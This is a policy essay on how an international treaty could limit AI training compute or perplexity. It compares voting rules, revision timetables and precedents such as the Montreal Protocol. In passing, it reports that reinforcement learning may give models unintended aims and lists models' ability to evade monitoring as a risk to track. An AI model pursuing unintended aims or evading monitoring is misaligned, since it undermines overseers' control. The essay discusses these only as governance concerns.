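Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. At each step the model assigns a probability *p* to the token that comes next. The average of −ln *p* over a test text is the model's loss, and perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A model that gives every correct token a one-in-eight chance has a perplexity of 8. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so a limit on capability would forbid models whose perplexity is below a certain value.

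Under the proposal, developers would agree on "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements" (quoted in Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026, *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*). They would not cross each limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a set milestone. On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman, made the broader case for limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Companies would have to show that their safeguards worked before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). These would be commitments between companies, but the parties to a compute treaty would face the same question if they wanted to change their measure.

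Perplexity is an attractive measure because nobody has to estimate an efficiency factor. When a developer finds a better way to pre-train, the model's perplexity falls even if its compute stays the same.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed the data and published Anthropic's own, but argued that loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), lists them.

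Perplexity does not capture the capability a model gains from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o1 had almost the same loss, but GPT-4o scored 127 on Anthropic's internal measure of general capability and o1 scored 142.5. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3, a later reasoning model, but scored 137 while o3 scored 149. A perplexity limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 first and allowed o3, the more capable model.

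Developers could also make the number look worse without weakening the model. Larsen and colleagues give the deliberately crude example of a model that never writes the letter Z. Because −ln *p* grows without bound as *p* approaches zero, a single token to which the model assigns zero probability makes its perplexity infinite. The model would then satisfy any limit and could still be extremely capable. Auditors would catch that trick, but they might disagree about whether an unusual way of dividing text into tokens was cheating or ordinary engineering.

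Kaplan also objects that limiting only pre-training would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which may be more likely to teach models aims their developers never intended. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks in which models practise, and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. According to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), Anthropic also warned that companies could use the time under a limit to find better training methods. Larsen and colleagues share this worry, because a company that later broke the limit could use those methods to catch up very quickly. They still support perplexity limits as part of a larger set of restraints, and expect the companies to improve the standard over time.

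These objections are serious, but most of them also apply to a limit on pre-training compute, which misses reinforcement learning too and encourages developers to look for better algorithms. The clearest difference is that a perplexity score is easier to game, because it depends on choices inside the company, while chips leave physical traces that inspectors can compare with a developer's declaration.

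A treaty should require an amendment, rather than a majority vote, to adopt perplexity as a limit. No formula converts 10^25 FLOP into a perplexity score, because the scaling laws that relate them assume fixed algorithms and data, as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute points out. A state therefore could not tell whether the new limit was stricter than the one it had ratified. Inspectors would also have to run a company's unreleased model on a secret test instead of counting chip time. The choice of measure also favours some companies over others, since a company strong in post-training does well under a limit that ignores it. The nearest precedent is the warming scale for HFCs, which the ozone parties introduced by amendment.

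A treaty can prepare for such a change by requiring developers to report perplexity from the start. Kaplan would also track capability after training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose monitoring how a company divides its compute. In their example of a slowdown, the share for capabilities research falls from 66% to 20%. If the treaty allows it, a vote could add measures like these to the list of what developers must report, but setting limits on them would require ratification.

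### A narrow power or a broad one

The narrowest useful clause would let a vote change only the compute limit. States would find it easy to accept because a single line would state everything the majority could change. Events in 2026 show what such a clause could do and where it would fail.

IT之家 reports that Anthropic called 10^26 FLOP a starting point when it supported California's law, and has recommended a threshold of 10^25 since June. McCandlish said that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some of the most advanced, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. He also said that relying on that threshold alone had left an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, outside regulation. If the problem is that capable models now need less compute, lowering the threshold is the right remedy, and the vote only needs the power to change that number.

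The power to lower a limit by vote is not enough when developers move to inputs that the rule ignores. If a treaty counts only pre-training, each cut gives companies another reason to spend on reinforcement learning, and the majority can respond only by cutting again, which penalizes only the developers who rely on pre-training. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a forum post, reports that Anthropic's figure includes post-training and calls the figure bad news for agreements that depend on verifying compute. Even a complete count therefore has limits, because if better algorithms have broken the close link between compute and capability, no weighting of the different kinds of compute will restore it.

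A clause that let a majority regulate any input or adopt any measure it thought necessary would, in principle, keep up with the technology better than any other. But it would require governments to accept in advance rules that other governments would choose, on technology that does not exist yet. The states with the largest AI industries would have the most to fear from such a clause, and a treaty without them would achieve little.

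The best compromise is a closed list of activities with adjustable weights. The treaty would name pre-training, post-training, generating training data and distillation, and a majority could change how much each counts toward the compute limit. This covers the most likely ways around the limit while letting each government see what it might have to give up. The list will still miss something, and the parties will need an amendment to add it.

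### Raising the limit, and how far one vote may go

The parties to the Montreal Protocol can loosen limits by adjustment, and did so in 2018 for a few small uses of HCFCs. The reasons to allow loosening are stronger for compute. Many of the proposed limits are precautions taken in ignorance, and experience may show that some were too strict. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants a very low limit, accepts that setting it too low would sacrifice a great deal of value. OpenAI's proposed limits could also loosen as confidence in safety techniques grows, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*. Cautious governments would also vote for fewer cuts if reversing one required an amendment.

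The parties can correct a limit that is too low more easily than one that is too high. A low limit deprives them of some useful models until the next vote. But if the limit is too high for a year, a developer can train a dangerous model in that time, and people can keep copying and running it after the limit is lowered. This justifies letting a vote raise the limit, but by smaller steps than it may lower it.

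The Protocol does not limit how large a single adjustment can be. In 1990 the parties replaced a 50% cut in CFCs with a complete phase-out. Companies could look for substitute chemicals, but a developer whose planned run becomes illegal may have no other use for a very expensive cluster. Even a tenfold change in the threshold is contentious. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected in November 2026 that a 10^25 threshold in US law could burden smaller developers, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026).

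A cap on how far each vote can lower the limit must still leave room to keep up with algorithmic progress. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year and each yearly vote can at most halve the limit, then after three years efficiency has grown 27-fold and the limit has fallen only to an eighth of its original value. The largest legal run would then be as capable as a run 3.4 times the original limit would have been at the start. If each vote could instead lower the limit by up to a factor of ten, the parties could keep pace, and a majority would still need three votes to go from 10^27 to 10^24.

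The cap also has to cover weights, or a majority could avoid it. If the parties halve the limit and double the weight of post-training at the same meeting, a developer may do only a quarter as much post-training as before. The cap should therefore apply to the limit divided by the weight. This would also stop a majority from removing every restriction on an input by reducing its weight to zero.

### Model wording

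The figures in square brackets are illustrations for a treaty that begins with a limit of 10^26 FLOP.

> 1. The Parties may by adjustment change the limit in Annex A and the weight of any input in Annex B.
>
> 2. Only an amendment may add an input to Annex B, replace training compute as the measure, or regulate an activity that this Treaty does not already regulate.
>
> 3. The "effective limit" for an input is the limit in Annex A divided by the weight of that input. The adjustments that a meeting adopts may not, taken together, lower any effective limit to less than [one tenth] of its previous value or raise it to more than [twice] that value. The Parties may exceed these steps by consensus.
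>
> 4. If an input has a weight of zero, paragraph 3 does not apply to the adjustment that first raises its weight above zero. The new weight may not exceed [1].
>
> 5. No adjustment may lower an effective limit below [10^24] FLOP.
>
> 6. An adjustment applies only to training that begins after the adjustment enters into force.

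## Evidence and timetable for revising the number

A power to revise a compute limit is useful only if the parties learn in time that the number is wrong and can change it soon afterwards. The Montreal Protocol requires fresh evidence at least every four years, and an adjustment takes about fourteen months from proposal to entry into force. That pace suited chemicals, but better training methods could make a compute limit several times too lax before an adjustment takes effect.

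### How the ozone panels work

Three panels supply the evidence for the reviews that Article 6 requires. The scientific panel reports on the ozone layer and how much each chemical harms it. The environmental-effects panel studies what extra ultraviolet light does to people, crops and materials. The technology and economics panel looks at substitutes, their cost and the uses that still lack a substitute. It reports every year as well as for the four-yearly review.

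The parties decide who sits on the panels and what they study. Members come from universities, government agencies and industry, and they serve as individual experts. The panels can set out options and estimate the effect of each, but the parties choose the limits. The technology panel also advises on which exemption requests to grant.

In its 1994 assessment, the scientific panel calculated that methyl bromide's ozone-depleting potential was roughly 0.6, not the 0.7 listed in the Protocol. The parties adopted the lower figure in December 1995 but delayed its effect until 1 January 1997, although their other adjustments from that meeting took effect in August 1996. The wait did little harm, since the old figure was only a sixth too high. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency grows sixfold a year, and at that rate it changes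 by about a sixth in a month.

The *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* attributes both the adjustments of December 1995 and those made 21 months later to assessments under Article 6. One assessment can therefore support several adjustments, but its evidence is older by the time the later ones are made.

### Who could advise on compute

Atmospheric scientists could measure ozone loss for themselves, and the Protocol requires governments to report their production and trade every year. A compute panel would depend on AI companies for much of its data, because nobody outside a company can directly observe how efficient its training methods are.

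The closest existing counterpart to an ozone assessment is the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, in which an international group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio reviews research on what AI systems can do, what risks they pose and how well safeguards work. The first edition came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026, with two shorter updates in between. The report cites a 2024 study's estimate that efficiency improves roughly two- to sixfold a year. Over fourteen months, that would be a 2.2- to 8.1-fold improvement, a range too wide to settle an argument about a limit.

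The evidence is also older than the report. The range matches a 2024 estimate that, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), used 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. Those models all predate OpenAI's o1 and other reasoning models. A yearly report can summarize only published research, so it may be years behind the technology even if it covers the latest papers.

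In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created another possible adviser, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Its forty members serve in a personal capacity, and it must publish a yearly summary of existing research that informs policy without prescribing it. Governments that distrust a body led by Western researchers might accept its findings more readily. But it covers the opportunities, risks and effects of AI in general, so the parties to a compute treaty would have to ask it for something much narrower. Neither the panel nor the Safety Report can require a company to disclose anything.

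Erben and colleagues, writing for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, set out a framework for adjusting the threshold that combines regular reviews with continuing assessment by regulators and expert groups. They also argue that science alone cannot settle when to update a threshold, because the answer depends on which models the law is meant to cover. That supports the ozone treaty's approach, in which experts report what each option would do and governments choose.

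A pool of fifteen outside experts worked on the study between September 2024 and June 2025, so it provides a design for a review but no permanent body to carry one out. The experts also had little data. Among the companies that had recently released reasoning models, only DeepSeek had shared detailed information about its training methods or compute use, and the experts relied partly on informal conversations with company employees. They write that they would probably have made different recommendations a year earlier.

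California law already requires a yearly review. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must assess whether the 10^26 definition still identifies frontier models, according to the department's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*. It must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply to them, and whether outsiders can verify that it applies. The department can only recommend that the legislature change the definition. An earlier version of the bill let the attorney general revise one of the definitions by regulation, but legislators removed that power, and a California Assembly analysis describes the department's role as offering guidance.

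For the first review, the department collected public input through an online form, where it told contributors to leave out confidential information. This excluded most of what a company knows about its own efficiency.

The missing data probably exist. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, guesses that AI companies measure their algorithmic progress every few months, and asks them to publish more of this data. Companies have commercial reasons to withhold it. When OpenAI released its perplexity figures, Pachocki acknowledged (as quoted by Mowshowitz) that they give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand". Kaplan, who published Anthropic's data, wrote that AI companies rarely share such information.

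Anthropic has gone somewhat further. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, it gave figures on how it allocates compute and said it planned to let outside evaluators see internal data. These disclosures are useful but voluntary, and each company decides what to measure. A treaty panel would need a legal right to the compute records and efficiency estimates of every developer near the limit. It could keep each company's figures secret and publish a combined estimate.

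### How much changes during the delay

Ho and colleagues first put AI models on a common scale of capability, using 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests. They then related a model's capability *C* to its training compute *F*:

*C* = *k* ln *F* + *b*.

Here *k* measures how much extra compute helps, and *b* measures the quality of the training methods. Models that a developer trained the same way share a *b*, so comparing them gives *k*. The average *k* across three generations of Meta's LLaMA models was 0.168. Among the most capable models from all developers, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell each year by a factor of *e*^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

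If efficiency grows by a factor of *g* each year, it grows by a factor of *g*^(*m*/12) in *m* months. The table applies this formula to the ozone timetable, using the sixfold rate and a slower one from 2024. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) gives the slower rate as a doubling every eight months, or 2.83-fold a year. The 26-month row assumes that a panel takes a full year to report and that a party proposes an adjustment on the day the panel reports.

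| Period | Months | Growth at sixfold a year | Growth at a doubling every eight months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption to entry into force | 8 | 3.3 | 2.0 |
| Proposal to entry into force | 14 | 8.1 | 3.4 |
| Start of panel's work to entry into force | 26 | 49 | 9.5 |
| Full assessment cycle | 48 | 1,296 | 64 |

Suppose the parties want to forbid any model that would take more than 10^26 FLOP to train with today's methods. They propose a limit of 10^26 FLOP, which enters into force fourteen months later. By then, a developer can train such a model with little more than 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP at the faster rate, and with 3 × 10^25 FLOP even at the slower rate.

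Under the ozone rules, the parties may settle the final figure at the meeting itself, so they could shrink this error by choosing a number to suit the technology they expect eight months later. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute reasoned in a similar way about its limit of 10^24. It expected an agreement to take effect in one or two years, and the compute needed for a given capability to fall at least threefold a year in the meantime. The limit would then depend on a forecast, however. If the parties allow for a 3.3-fold gain in efficiency over the eight months and efficiency only doubles, the new limit will be 1.65 times stricter than they intended.

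Forecasts of this kind are very uncertain. The three LLaMA generations imply yearly gains of 5, 4 and 20 times, and the range widens to between 1 and 50 once Ho and colleagues allow for statistical error. The limit would never go out of date at the bottom of that range, but would be 96 times too lax after fourteen months at the top. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* gives a narrower range for the 2024 estimate, with compute needs halving every 4.5 to 14.3 months, or changing by 2 to 8.6 times over fourteen months. The same paper also cites an estimate of 3.2-fold a year, based on the falling price of running AI models after allowing for cheaper hardware, so a separate kind of data supports the slower rate.

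These studies are also poorly matched to a treaty's purpose. Ho and colleagues warn that their tests probably lean towards mathematics and reasoning, but governments negotiating a compute limit would worry more about weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Efficiency may be growing faster or slower in those areas.

Past rates might not continue under a treaty. Some new methods help large training runs much more than small ones. In Davidson's example, which uses invented numbers, a technique improves efficiency by 10% at 10^20 FLOP and fourfold at 10^25. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* argues that much of the measured progress may therefore come from growing compute budgets, and less of it from a steady supply of new ideas. If so, a treaty that stopped budgets from growing would also slow efficiency gains, and its limit would remain effective for longer than the table suggests.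 But companies that could no longer add compute would have more reason to use it efficiently. Since the AI industry has never worked under a binding international limit, a panel would have to measure the rate again after a limit took effect.

### Ways to act faster

The most direct remedy is to shorten the steps between proposal and entry into force.

| Timetable | Months | Growth at sixfold a year | Growth at a doubling every eight months |
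|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone timetable | 14 | 8.1 | 3.4 |
| Two months' notice | 10 | 4.5 | 2.4 |
| Six months' notice, in force on adoption | 6 | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| Two months' notice, in force on adoption | 2 | 1.3 | 1.2 |

Shorter notice is hardest on governments with few AI specialists, which need the time to work out how a proposal would affect them. A treaty could reduce the problem by putting the compute limit on the agenda of every annual meeting. Governments would then know in advance that the limit was up for revision, and two months might be enough to study the panel's latest report.

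Immediate entry into force gives companies and legislatures no time to prepare. A developer that has rented chips for a run next month may have to cancel it. A long gap is also a problem if the new limit applies only to training that begins after it takes effect, because developers then have eight months after the vote to start runs under the old limit. Ten thousand chips that each sustain 10^15 operations a second could finish two runs of 10^26 FLOP in that time. A reasonable compromise is a fixed date two or three months after adoption, written into the treaty so that a delay in the depositary's notice can't postpone it.

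These changes save months, but a four-year assessment cycle can delay a revision by years. A yearly assessment would limit the age of the evidence, but each report would cover fewer new models, and experts would have less time to check companies' figures. A standing panel could also watch for sudden changes. In simulations, Ho and colleagues' method usually detected a doubling in the pace of progress within two or three months, but it also raised false alarms in 38% of simulations in which the pace had not changed.

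At that error rate, most alarms could be false. Suppose a panel runs the test every quarter, the pace doubles in one quarter out of ten, and the test catches every doubling. In a hundred tests, the panel would get ten true alarms and about 34 false ones. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend the method only as a prompt for further investigation. An alarm could justify convening the panel early, but it shouldn't change the limit by itself.

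#### Scheduled reductions

A treaty can also reduce the limit automatically unless the parties vote to stop the cut, as the original Montreal Protocol did with the halving of CFC consumption planned for 1998.

Suppose a treaty starts with a limit of 10^26 FLOP and divides it by three each year. After four years the limit is 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP. If efficiency has doubled every eight months, the largest legal run is then equivalent to a run of 0.79 times the original limit using today's methods, so the schedule has cut the limit slightly too far. If efficiency has grown sixfold a year, the largest legal run is equivalent to 16 times the original limit. That is a large error, but without any cuts it would have been 1,296 times.

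Governments consent to such a schedule when they ratify the treaty, and companies can plan around it for years. The drawback is that cuts continue even when the evidence for them is weak, because the states that want to stop one have to gather the votes. Setting a floor below which the limit can't fall reduces the harm this can do. The approach also works only for a limit that should fall. It wouldn't suit a threshold meant to identify the leading models, because the compute used to train the largest ones has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

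#### Emergency changes

A treaty could let a small committee lower the limit immediately in an emergency. The change would lapse after perhaps six months unless the full meeting confirmed it. This is the fastest remedy but the hardest for governments to accept, because a few of them would bind the rest on evidence that nobody has had time to check.

A lower limit may also be the wrong tool, because it does nothing about a dangerous model that already exists. If it exempts training that has begun, it also doesn't stop the run that caused the alarm. Regulators need a power over particular models and runs. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft provides one by letting the treaty's governing body pause any training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. In November 2026, a California report recommended that the state be able to order the immediate shutdown of a model in an emergency,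 according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). This is still only a recommendation, but it keeps the emergency power separate from the definition of which models the law covers.

Of these remedies, scheduled reductions fit the problem best. Governments already know that efficiency will improve, so requiring a new majority each time it does makes little sense. A yearly vote can correct the schedule when the panel finds that the real rate differs from the one assumed, which is easier than setting the whole limit again.

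### Signs that the timetable is too slow

The clearest warning that a threshold needs revising is that developers train leading models below it, and this has already happened with the American figure of 10^26. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports Kaplan's December disclosure that most Claude models released in 2026 used less compute than that. Many of them used "considerably less", according to a line backslashN quotes from the disclosure.

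In the 38 months since the executive order of October 2023 introduced the 10^26 figure, efficiency would have grown 27-fold at the slower rate and about 290-fold at the faster one. The figure was already more than two years old when California's law, which also uses it, took effect.

The law may still cover Anthropic despite Kaplan's statement. As the forum user Vladimir Nesov noted in a reply to backslashN, "most" means the company's largest models could still exceed 10^26. One such model would make Anthropic a "frontier developer" under California's definition. Its smaller models still fall outside the definition of a "frontier model", even though some were among the most capable of the year.

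The disclosure also showed how far off outside estimates can be. Nesov, who models the costs of AI training in detail, had guessed that Anthropic first trained its Opus 4 models with 3 × 10^26 low-precision operations. He now thinks several of them took less than 10^26. A treaty panel relying on estimates like his would have concluded that the threshold covered models that were in fact below it.

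The parties could watch for other signs as well:

- Developers declare many runs just below the limit, which suggests that they can get what they want without crossing it.
- The parties make the largest cut the treaty allows at several meetings in a row, and the panel still reports that the limit is too high.
- Serious incidents involve models that the treaty doesn't cover.
- The panel's main efficiency estimate uses only models that are older than the current limit.

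A timetable can also be too fast. If developers keep asking for exemptions to train models that inspectors find harmless, the cuts are probably faster than the evidence justifies.

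## Designing the vote and keeping outvoted states in the treaty

A lower compute limit achieves little if the states that train the most powerful models refuse to accept it after losing the vote. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) contains a draft ban on training above 10^24 FLOP that the parties would review at least once a year. A future agency would adjust the limit, but the draft has no voting rule for the agency or the parties. Since no compute treaty is in force, the best available test of a voting rule is to apply it to today's distribution of computing power among countries.

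### Three voting rules on current figures

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks trends in AI, estimates that in May 2025 the United States had about three-quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance, which is the combined speed of linked AI chips. China had 15%, leaving about 10% for everyone else. Suppose that these two and 118 other states join a compute treaty, and that the 118 hold the remaining 10%. A party proposes to lower the limit from 10^26 to 3 × 10^25 FLOP, and all 120 states vote under one of these rules:

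- Two-thirds of states, or 80 votes, can adopt the change.
- The 80 states must also hold at least half of the parties' compute. This is the ozone treaty's 1987 rule, with compute in place of chemical consumption.
- The 80 states must include a majority of those that host frontier developers (the companies that train the most advanced models) and a majority of the rest. This adapts the double majority that the ozone treaty has used since 1990.

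The table treats the United States and China as the only states that host frontier developers.

| States in favour | Votes | Share of compute | Two-thirds of states | Two-thirds plus half of compute | Double majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All except the United States | 119 | 25% | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| All except China | 119 | 85% | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| All except both | 118 | 10% | Passes | Fails | Fails |
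| Both, plus 70 others | 72 | Over 90% | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Both, plus 78 others | 80 | Over 90% | Passes | Passes | Passes |

Under the first rule, states with a tenth of the world's compute could impose a limit on the two that have the rest. Many of the states voting for it would have almost no AI data centres. According to *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026), the ten largest national markets will have 93% of AI-oriented data-centre capacity by 2030 if companies carry out their published plans. The other states would give up little by voting for a low limit, but they would have a legitimate interest in the result because a dangerous model could harm them too.

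The effect of a voting rule also depends on which states are members. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) imagines a treaty between China and the 32 NATO countries. If each state had one vote, the NATO countries could outvote China 32 to 1 on every change, so China would have even more reason than the United States to reject a simple two-thirds rule.

The compute test gives the United States a veto and China none. A state with a share *s* of compute can block a change alone if the others' share, 1 − *s*, is less than the required share *q*. The United States, with 75% of compute, therefore has a veto whenever *q* is above 25%, while China, with 15%, has one only when *q* is above 85%. The result is the same for any *q* between those two figures.

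Other estimates lead to the same conclusion, with the American share above half on each measure. *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* puts the American share of AI-oriented capacity at 67% in 2024 and 73% in 2030. It gives China only 5% in 2030, though it counts published plans and may miss much Chinese construction. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts China's current share at around 11%, measured by the power its chips use.

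A compute test also needs a rule for assigning compute to countries. Five American companies owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, and they have data centres in many countries. If one of them runs a large site in Malaysia and the treaty counts chips by location, Malaysia gains voting power from machines that an American company controls.

Total compute is a poor guide to frontier training because most of it probably doesn't go to the leading developers, according to Epoch AI. A country could gain influence over training limits by hosting chips used only to run models for customers. The test would also reward states for building more data centres, although it would give them a reason to declare the ones they have. Fixing the shares in a base year would remove the reward for building, but the figures would soon be out of date, because world AI compute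 has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

### A frontier group with two members

Under a double majority, the result depends on how many states are in the frontier group. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* places the United States and China far ahead of other countries in AI development. A chart by the writer Dror Poleg, based on Epoch AI's database of notable models, shows the two countries with nearly all the estimated compute used for frontier training. If they are the only members of the group, a majority requires both votes, so each has a veto.

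| Members of the frontier group | Votes needed for a majority | Votes that block |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 5 | 3 | 3 |

Adding a third state removes both vetoes. If the United Kingdom joined the group, it could side with either the United States or China to outvote the other. If France joined as well, a state would need one ally to block a change, and the United States would find one more easily than China.

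The ozone treaty has about 50 parties in its smaller group, so moving one country rarely changes who can block a decision. If a compute treaty's frontier group had only two members, each would have a veto, and a majority that controlled membership of the group could end both vetoes by admitting a third state. An automatic membership test, such as whether a company has trained a model above a certain size in the country, would prevent this. But the vetoes could still disappear if a third country met the test.

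Negotiators who want both states to have a veto should therefore name them in the treaty. *Treaty amendment procedures* (Bélanger and Morin, 2023) describes a precedent in the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which restricts nuclear tests. A majority can amend it and bind states that did not agree, but only with the approval of all the "Original Parties", the nuclear powers that negotiated it.

The International Tropical Timber Agreement of 2006 has a more elaborate rule. It gives 1,000 votes to the countries that produce timber and 1,000 to those that consume it, and divides each group's votes partly by market share. A proposed amendment needs two-thirds of the votes cast by producers and 60% of those cast by consumers, and those votes must come from at least half the members of each group.

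If a compute treaty divided 1,000 votes between its two frontier states in proportion to their compute and applied the producers' rule, the United States would have 833 votes and China 167. The United States could pass a change alone, because it would have more than two-thirds of the votes and, as one of two members, make up half the group. China could neither pass a change nor block one. Weighted votes within a group therefore bring back the imbalance of the 1987 rule.

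A vote is still useful when two frontier states can veto the result. A change that both accept would bind the other 118 states without separate ratifications, so a country with a growing AI industry could not escape it by refusing to ratify. However, either frontier state could keep an outdated limit in place for years.

Scheduled reductions would lower that cost, because a veto would then apply to postponing a cut. China could keep a cut that the United States wanted to stop, and the United States could do the same to China. A clause that combines the two ideas might read:

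Under the draft rules, the Parties must make every effort to adopt adjustments by consensus. If they fail, a two-thirds majority of the Parties present and voting may adopt an adjustment, provided that no State listed in Annex C votes against it. An adjustment binds every Party, including those that voted against it or did not vote. Each reduction scheduled in Annex A takes effect unless the Parties decide, by the same majority, to postpone it. The Parties may change Annex C only by consensus.

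The words "votes against it" allow a listed state to abstain. A government that could accept a lower limit, but did not want to defend it at home, could let the change pass without voting for it.

### How rarely treaties bind dissenting states

Bélanger and Morin surveyed 691 multilateral environmental agreements signed between 1857 and 2015. They found amendment provisions in 335 and counted 491 procedures, since many treaties have one for the main text and another for the annexes. They sorted the procedures by whether a single state can block a change for everyone and whether a state can remain a member without accepting the change.

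| Type of procedure | Can one state block a change for everyone? | Can it stay in without accepting the change? | Number of procedures | Average amendments per treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard veto | Yes | Does not arise | 166 (34%) | 0.87 |
| Soft veto | Yes, when the parties adopt it | Yes, by not ratifying | 100 (20%) | 0.62 |
| Soft majority | No | Yes | 193 (39%) | 2.75 |
| Hard majority | No | No | 30 (6%) | 1.40 |

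The remaining two procedures were too unclear to classify. Of the 30 in the last row, 14 treat a state that does not accept a change as having left the treaty. The other 16 could bind a state without its consent, unless it withdrew.

Most of those 16 concern minor matters. Under the International Plant Protection Convention, for example, an amendment binds every party only if it creates no new obligations. A few allow more substantial changes. A simple majority can amend the treaty that makes Africa a nuclear-weapon-free zone, and amendments to an agreement on the West and Central African coast do not require ratification. But Bélanger and Morin found that neither had been amended.

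Bélanger and Morin probably did not count the ozone treaty's adjustment clause, Article 2(9), among the 16, though they don't say so. They list the Protocol's annexes among their examples of annexes that matter but never mention the clause, and they describe joint decisions by the parties as an alternative to amendment. Bastid-Burdeau and Fitzmaurice, who studied decisions by treaty conferences, thought Article 2(9) was the only clause in an environmental treaty that explicitly gave the power to bind every party in this way. By either count, a compute treaty with a binding vote would be very unusual.

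Powerful states seem to avoid hard-majority procedures, in which a vote also binds the states that lose it. The United States and Russia appear less often than other countries in treaties with a hard majority and more often in those with a hard veto. China appears more often in treaties with a soft majority, which lets a state stay out of a change. That may not reflect a Chinese preference, because China has joined fewer of the treaties studied than most of the countries compared, and the ones it joins tend to be large.

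Bélanger and Morin also measured how far one member dominates a treaty. They took the richest member's share of the members' combined GDP and subtracted the share it would have if all members were equally rich. For hard-veto treaties, the median difference was 0.20 and the upper quartile was 0.51, while no other type of treaty had an upper quartile above 0.30. The same calculation with compute in place of GDP gives 0.75 − 1/120, or about 0.74, for the 120-state example. If dominance in compute affects negotiators the way wealth does, the United States will insist on a veto.

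The survey cannot establish that it would. It covers only treaties that governments concluded, so it omits any that a great power rejected because of the voting rule. Its correlations might also reflect the treaties' subjects or number of members. And the United States did join the Montreal Protocol, whose adjustments can bind it even when it votes against them. The survey does show that drafters of a compute treaty could point to very few precedents, and to hardly any in which an important state had to obey.

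### Whether states must consent to each change

The case for majority rule starts from the idea of a global public good, a benefit that no country can be kept from enjoying. An intact ozone layer protects a country whether or not it gave up CFCs, so each government is tempted to leave the effort to others. If an obligation binds only the states that consent to it, reluctant states can avoid it by withholding consent.

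*The Decay of Consent* (Krisch 2014) traces how this argument has put pressure on the traditional view that treaties bind only states that consent to them. The critics it quotes include the legal scholar Andrew Guzman, who calls the "commitment to consent" a major problem for international law. Laurence Helfer, another legal scholar, writes that voluntary treaty-making often leads to poor results. Their argument applies readily to AI, because a country that trains a dangerous model keeps the profits and the military advantage while everyone shares the risk.

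Krisch partly sympathizes with this view but finds it one-sided because it neglects the question of who ought to decide. He also cites the political scientist Fritz Scharpf, who originally argued that good results can justify a decision that leaves nobody worse off, but not one that harms some people to benefit others. A lower compute limit could easily do the latter, since American and Chinese companies would bear most of the cost. Voters in those countries would have no say over the governments that outvoted theirs.

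On the opposing view, a state is bound only by rules it has accepted. Meyer (2014), in *Collective Decision-Making in International Governance*, calls the traditional form a "contractual treaty", since nobody is bound by a contract they did not sign. He cites the US Senate as an example of how much states value this control. It has declined to approve even treaties with broad bipartisan support, partly because it feared letting international bodies decide what the country must do.

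The usual argument for binding an outvoted state is that it consented in advance, when it ratified a treaty that allows majority votes. Krisch describes this as consent "at one remove". The argument is good when the state could see what it might have to accept. A government that ratifies a limit of 10^26 FLOP, with a floor of 10^24 and a cap on each cut, knows how far votes can lower the limit. The argument is much weaker if the majority can regulate any use of computers it considers dangerous, because no government could have known in advance what it was agreeing to.

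Advance consent also has to be explicit. Bastid-Burdeau and Fitzmaurice discuss the global tobacco control treaty, whose conference may take the decisions "necessary to promote its effective implementation", by a three-quarters vote if it has to. The legal scholar Lukasz Gruszczynski argues that such general wording does not show that states agreed to obey decisions they had voted against. The same objection could be raised against a compute treaty that provided only for the parties to "review and update" the threshold.

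States sometimes have good reasons to give this consent. Meyer argues that a standing body with fixed membership guarantees each state a place in later negotiations, even if its power declines. That guarantee could appeal to both leading AI powers. Finke cites an estimate that American models have been about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, but neither government can be sure who will lead in ten years. Each may find a rule that restrains the leader more acceptable because it could later be the one behind.

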